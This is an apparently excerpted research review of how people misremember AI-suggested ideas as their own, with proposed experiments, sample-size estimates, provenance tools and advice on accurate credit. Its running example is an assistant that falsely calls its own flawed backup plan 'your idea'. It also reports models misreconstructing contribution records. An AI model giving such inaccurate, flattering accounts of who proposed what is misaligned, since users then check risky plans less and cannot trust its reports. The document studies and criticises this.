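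Prior agreement must vary separately from credit, because Trouche and colleagues' results might reflect disagreement with an argument's conclusion and have nothing to do with its author. Researchers could ask participants for their opinions first, but an assistant can hardly call a plan "your idea" to someone who has just argued against it. Instead, before seeing each suggestion, participants could read a short note about the general approach. A random half would get a note in favour, such as "a nightly copy is cheap and simple", and the others a note of the same length against it. The notes would not mention the planted flaws. The main explanations would then predict different results:

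| Explanation | Expected effect of "your idea" compared with "my suggestion" |
|---|---|
| People are lenient towards their own ideas | They reject fewer flawed and fewer sound suggestions, with little change in d′ |
| People look less hard for faults in their own ideas | They spend less time, run fewer tests and have a lower d′ |
| Only agreement matters | No difference among people who read the same note, but less checking after a favourable note |
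| Responsibility makes people careful | They run more tests and catch more flaws |
| People weigh trust in themselves against trust in AI | Less checking by people who trust themselves more than the AI, and more checking by the others |

If the wording makes some people more careful and others less careful, the average effect could be close to zero even though the wording strongly affects both groups. To detect this, researchers would have to ask participants, before the assistant says anything, how much they trust themselves and the AI on the subject.

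The same experiment could also cover later reviewers and error reports. New participants could review the accepted plans after reading either that a colleague had the idea or that an AI did. A week later, the original participants could learn that one of the plans had failed and write a short account of what went wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) similarly asked people who had played games with several AI advisers to say when each one had given bad advice.

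### How many people it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% two-sided test, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Gregg and colleagues provide the only effect sizes available for a change of wording like this one. Detecting an effect of d = 0.34 would take 136 people per group, and detecting d = 0.23 would take 297, so an experiment with three groups would need about 410 to 890 people. Tao and colleagues had 65 people in each of their two main groups, enough to detect effects of about d = 0.49 or larger. A study of that size would probably miss an effect of the size Gregg and colleagues found, and researchers might wrongly conclude that false credit is harmless.

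Even 297 participants could be too few. Gregg and colleagues measured how plausible people found a theory, and the effect on catching errors may be smaller. If false credit affects only people who believe it, those who don't will lower the average effect. Suppose believing the credit shifts someone's checking by 0.34 standard deviations, but only 30% of participants believe it. The difference between the groups is then about 0.10 standard deviations, and each group needs about 1,500 people. A pilot study should therefore test whether the wording changes people's beliefs before researchers pay for the full experiment.

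Testing whether the effect of credit depends on agreement takes even more people. Researchers have to measure the effect of "your idea" separately among people who read the favourable note and people who read the unfavourable one, then subtract one effect from the other. That calculation uses four group averages instead of two, each with its own random error, so each group must be twice as large to give the same precision. With twice as many groups, the test needs four times as many people in total. If false credit shifted checking by 0.34 in one condition and not at all in the other, the test would need about 1,090 people, compared with 272 for a simple comparison of two wordings. If the effect in one condition were half that in the other, it would need about 4,350.

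Researchers could reduce these numbers by showing each participant both wordings. But a participant who sees the assistant take credit for one suggestion and credit them with the next may well guess what the experiment is about.

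## What helps people check ideas whose AI origin is hidden or forgotten?

An organisation can try to stop people from mistaking an AI's ideas for their own, or it can get them to check ideas properly regardless of who they think came up with them. Most of the tools that researchers have built are designed to keep showing people where each idea came from. But the best evidence of people catching more flaws comes from an experiment that required them to give a reason for every suggestion they accepted or rejected. Warning people that AI can mislead them is easier than either approach, but general warnings changed little in the writing experiments.

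### Keeping the source in view

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to say who proposed what, for example by calling the backup plan "my suggestion". Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps people catch flaws, and it won't help the office manager much in six months if she has forgotten the chat. By then she would need a record of where each idea came from, preferably one that software had kept while she worked.

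*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a text editor that records the AI's contributions to a piece of writing. Text pasted from GPT-4 appears in orange, and writers can mark a passage green if the AI influenced it. A chart shows the AI's share of the text, and a timeline links each prompt to the passages that came from it. Thirteen creative writers spent 20 minutes on a story with this editor and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chatbot beside a text box.

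AI-written text made up 3.5% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.7% of those written without it, although the writers asked GPT-4 for new material about equally often in both cases. They were also more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own names (4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.39). Seeing the AI's share apparently didn't make the work feel less like theirs.

But the drop in AI-written text may be partly due to how the editor counts it. When a writer rewords a passage, the editor removes the orange and counts the passage as the writer's own. One participant said the highlighting "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". A writer who rewords an AI's idea to get rid of the colour ends up with an AI idea in human words, the combination that people in the memory experiment were worst at tracing. Writers could mark these passages green, and did so for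 about 3% of the text, but only where they noticed the AI's influence and chose to record it. Hoque and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more mistakes.

Tools that measure how similar a draft is to an AI's text also fail when the writer rewords that text. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first had 47 people write two pieces about a short story, one of them with an AI's suggestion on screen. People's writing was somewhat closer to the suggestion in wording, structure and tone when they had seen it, mainly when it was a full answer rather than a list of points. Welzel and Vincent then built an editor into which people paste any AI output they consult. As they write, bars beside the draft show how similar it is to that output.

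Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. Most noticed the bars move when they copied or paraphrased, and one tried to lower them. Another looked at the bars and concluded, "I could rely more on it". Four people are too few to show how common these reactions are. The study also didn't measure whether the students' writing was correct. A low bar doesn't mean that the writer thought of the idea or that the idea is sound.

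Recording people's requests to the AI avoids some of this trouble. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a system in which people type instructions to an AI agent inside the document, next to the passage they want changed. Reactant saves each instruction with the text before and after it, and traces individual words back through later rewording. If the office manager had written her backup instructions this way, she could click on "replace the previous copy" and find that she had asked only for "something about backups".

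Three researchers used Reactant for more than four months. One of them, puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, used Reactant's record to trace it to a vague instruction that had also led the agent to change another file. The researcher had already noticed the problem, so this doesn't show that records help people notice problems. Xiao didn't compare Reactant with other tools. The record also doesn't show where every change came from. Of 62 saved versions of the introduction to Xiao's own paper, 23 came from changes made outside Reactant, which could be the author's typing or text pasted from somewhere else.

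Software should save the record as the work happens, because a model asked to reconstruct it later can get it wrong, as Claude did when it colour-coded the essay it wrote with Tuor. One of Xiao's users asks an AI agent why a sentence reads as it does, then sensibly checks the answer against the saved history.

A record of the AI's contributions helps people most when it shows them what to check. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) presents InkSync, an editor that warns users when an AI's edit might introduce a factual error, helps them verify it, and keeps a trace so that they or someone else can audit the AI's contributions later. Two usability studies supported this approach. However, InkSync might not have caught the flaw in the backup plan, because a script can overwrite the only good copy without containing a false statement.

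Many tools keep no lasting record of which words came from the AI. Zhang and colleagues built a writing assistant that marked the AI's words while people decided whether to accept them, but the finished document did not keep the marks. They suggest faint highlighting or margin marks that stay with the text.

### Why disclosure from memory is unreliable

Institutions often ask people who have finished a piece of work to declare their use of AI. According to Zindulka and colleagues, journals may require this for manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and courts may ask lawyers which parts of a document an AI wrote, sometimes months after filing it. Some policies cover ideas as well as wording. When Hoque and colleagues reviewed such policies in 2023, the Association for Computational Linguistics asked authors to acknowledge ideas taken from an AI even if they used none of its text.

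People are especially bad at remembering where ideas came from. Suppose a researcher has written up ten of an AI's ideas in her own words, and the AI has written up ten of hers. If she remembers the sources as well as participants in the memory experiment did after a week, she will correctly disclose about four of the AI's ideas and wrongly disclose about four of her own as the AI's. A journal editor reading her disclosure statement would learn almost nothing about which ideas were the AI's.

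Asking her to certify that she is sure would not help, since participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right in either case. They also overestimated their overall accuracy at identifying the source of ideas by about 12%.

A wrong disclosure is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that teachers and reviewers ask for logs along with the finished work and not demand certainty about where every idea came from. In the University of Bayreuth press release, Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to give details of their AI use from memory, and advises documenting the process from the start. A journal that wants such records has to say so before authors start writing. A court that can't get a log could ask whether the lawyer has checked every case the document cites. The lawyer can answer that by rechecking the cases, but can't improve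 a poor memory of which ideas came from an AI.

Participants remembered the source of an AI's idea much better when the AI had also written the sentence expressing it. People shouldn't give an AI more work just to remember the source better, but Zindulka and colleagues draw on this finding to give designers useful advice: keep the assistant's role consistent. An assistant asked to proofread a plan should not add new ideas along with the corrections, but it could offer them in a separate window.

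Software that detects AI-generated ideas might one day help when there is no record of where an idea came from. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to outline a document's points and another to judge whether the outline looks like a person's or an AI's. It flagged as AI 68% of 50 stories that people had written themselves from outlines of AI-written stories, while a leading detector that works from the full text flagged 8%. IdeaLens flagged only 7% of documents that models had written from detailed human outlines.

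This is impressive, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about the backup plan. Rajendhran and colleagues trained IdeaLens on documents of at least 500 words, and it does worse on short texts. It also labels every text "human" or "AI", even when both contributed ideas. Most of the stories it missed contained fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers generally followed the outline but added events or details of their own. Developing an AI's idea may therefore hide its origin from the software as well as from the person developing it. Rajendhran and colleagues warn against using the software's result alone as proof that someone used AI.

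Records of AI use also have drawbacks. One of the writers who tried HaLLMark feared that readers would "nitpick" a text whose AI use was fully disclosed, and another didn't want readers to judge a story only by the percentage its author had written. Hoque and colleagues worry that publishers could use such tools for surveillance. If people expect a record to count against them, they can easily avoid it by asking a chatbot on their phone and typing in its idea by hand.

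### Asking for a reason

Requiring people to justify each decision can help them check ideas better, even when they know the ideas came from an AI. Tao and colleagues showed this in their experiment with four sound and four flawed suggestions. One group of 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The screen warned everyone that AI can make mistakes.

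| What students had to do | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 65% | 81% | 31% | 0.49 |
| Accept or reject and give a reason | 41% | 86% | 16% | 1.31 |

Giving reasons made students more discerning and not just stricter, since they accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, though that difference could be due to chance. Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. Among students who decided one at a time, 31% accepted everything, about the same as the 32% who accepted the whole list at once in a third group that had that option.

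Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote something like "it's reasonable", repeated the benefits the AI had promised, or relied on a general rule such as "extra evidence always nice". Some who rejected one wrote only that it was unnecessary. Of the students who rejected the suggestion that cited invented references, only 14 gave doubts about its truth as a reason. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant, and they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

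Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those asked for reasons took a median of about five minutes to make all eight decisions, compared with about two minutes for the others. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally meet, so the acceptance rates don't show how many bad suggestions people accept in everyday use. Three extra minutes are still worth spending on a plan that could destroy a charity's records, but people would soon tire of justifying every spelling correction.

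The method could fail when people believe the idea is their own. Trouche and colleagues' participants became less accurate after writing reasons for their own quick answers, because they mostly defended what they already thought. Tao and colleagues' students knew they were judging an AI's suggestions, and could reject one without giving up an idea of their own. If the office manager thinks the backup plan is hers and is asked why it is good, she may just argue for it. Asking her what would have to go wrong for the charity to lose its data might work better. That question doesn't depend on who had the idea, but researchers would need to test whether it helps.

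### Other people, and pretending to be one

A colleague who took no part in the chat may check the plan better, because they don't misremember it as their own idea and aren't attached to it. The evidence for this is indirect. Participants in Trouche and colleagues' study judged arguments more accurately when they thought a stranger had written them, but no study appears to have measured how many extra flaws such a reviewer catches in AI ideas that someone else has mistaken for their own. Human code review also declined at the company He and colleagues studied, which suggests that reviewers' time is scarce. An organisation might therefore reserve these reviews for decisions that are hard to reverse, and give the reviewer the chat as well as the plan. Holding people accountable for the result may also help, since it improved checking in some experiments.

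Someone working alone could try reading the plan as if a stranger had sent it. Trouche and colleagues got people to do this by deceiving them, but a person who only pretends still thinks the idea is hers and, unlike their participants, has no other answer to defend. Koehler and Harvey's experiment suggests that thinking of an alternative herself may not make her more doubtful, so she might do better to ask a colleague for a rival plan.

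She could also paste the plan into a new chat and present it as someone else's. This should at least avoid the bias towards users' own work that Naveed and Fain reported, although they measured how positive the feedback was, not how many flaws the model found.

### The case for letting people feel ownership

People may not bother to carry out a plan if they feel it belongs to a chatbot. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 US adults to write about their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

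The AI's goals scored higher on the usual standards, such as being specific and measurable (4.69 out of five, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves). But people felt much less ownership of the AI's goals (4.19 out of seven, against 6.22) and less commitment to them (4.53 against 6.05). Two weeks later, 332 participants reported what they had done. Of those who had written their own goals, 73% had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals.

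People who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act later, and ownership statistically accounted for about a third of the difference between the groups. This doesn't prove that ownership made them act. The AI had only a short reflection from each person to work from, so the goals it wrote may have suited their lives less well, which could have lowered both ownership and action. People also usually care more about personal goals than about database backups. Even so, someone has to practise restoring files and notice when the nightly copy stops running, and the office manager may be more willing to do this for a backup plan that feels like hers.

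Giving people false credit for an AI's ideas might therefore do some good. Chi and colleagues' participants knew that an AI had written the goals, and the experiment can't show whether they felt less ownership because they knew this or because they had done too little of the work. If knowing lowered their sense of ownership, then plainly labelling an AI's ideas could make people less likely to follow through, and calling the plan "your idea" might reverse that. False credit would do little if the problem was too little work, and people would need to contribute more.

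Chi and colleagues favour the second explanation. They recommend that people write a first draft and let the AI suggest revisions, but they did not test this. Maier and colleagues' experiments on inventing products give the recommendation some support, because people felt more ownership when a model asked them questions than when it rewrote their idea. Starting with the user's draft should also make forgetting less dangerous, because users who forget would probably credit the AI with their own ideas, and might then check those ideas more. Any ideas the AI added while revising would still need labels.

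### Giving credit accurately

An assistant can acknowledge what a user really contributed without handing over the rest. In the backup case it wrote, "Here's your idea for a rolling nightly backup, ready to run." It could have written this instead:

> You told me you were worried about backups. I suggested copying the database every night and overwriting the previous copy to save space, and you agreed. I don't know how far back you might need to go to recover lost data, so could you check that one copy is enough before you run this script?

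This version credits the office manager with raising the problem and approving the plan, both of which she can confirm by scrolling up. It makes clear that the assistant chose to overwrite the old copy. The last sentence also points out a decision that nobody has examined. The assistant could write that sentence without spotting the flaw, as long as it recognised that it had made a choice without asking her. An experiment would need to test that sentence separately, because it might help more than the accurate credit does.

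The assistant should not claim too much credit either. If she had asked for a nightly copy herself, the assistant should say so. Many ideas have no single author, and for those the assistant can describe the order of events without dividing up the credit: "You mentioned that disk space was tight, so I suggested overwriting the old copy."

The current models that Zhou and colleagues tested sometimes gave users too much credit for ideas and often gave them too little. A simple rule would make it easier to check a model's claims about who proposed an idea. Before crediting a user with an idea, the assistant should find the message in which the user proposed it. If there isn't one, it should call the idea its own suggestion. The rule would sometimes fail, for instance when a user had hinted at an idea too vaguely for the assistant to recognise it.

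Users may dislike being reminded which ideas came from the AI. Naveed and Fain's participants felt less respected by a model that put accuracy before agreement, and few people want an account of who said what after every reply. An assistant could give that account only for choices where a mistake would do serious harm, such as overwriting the only backup of donor records.
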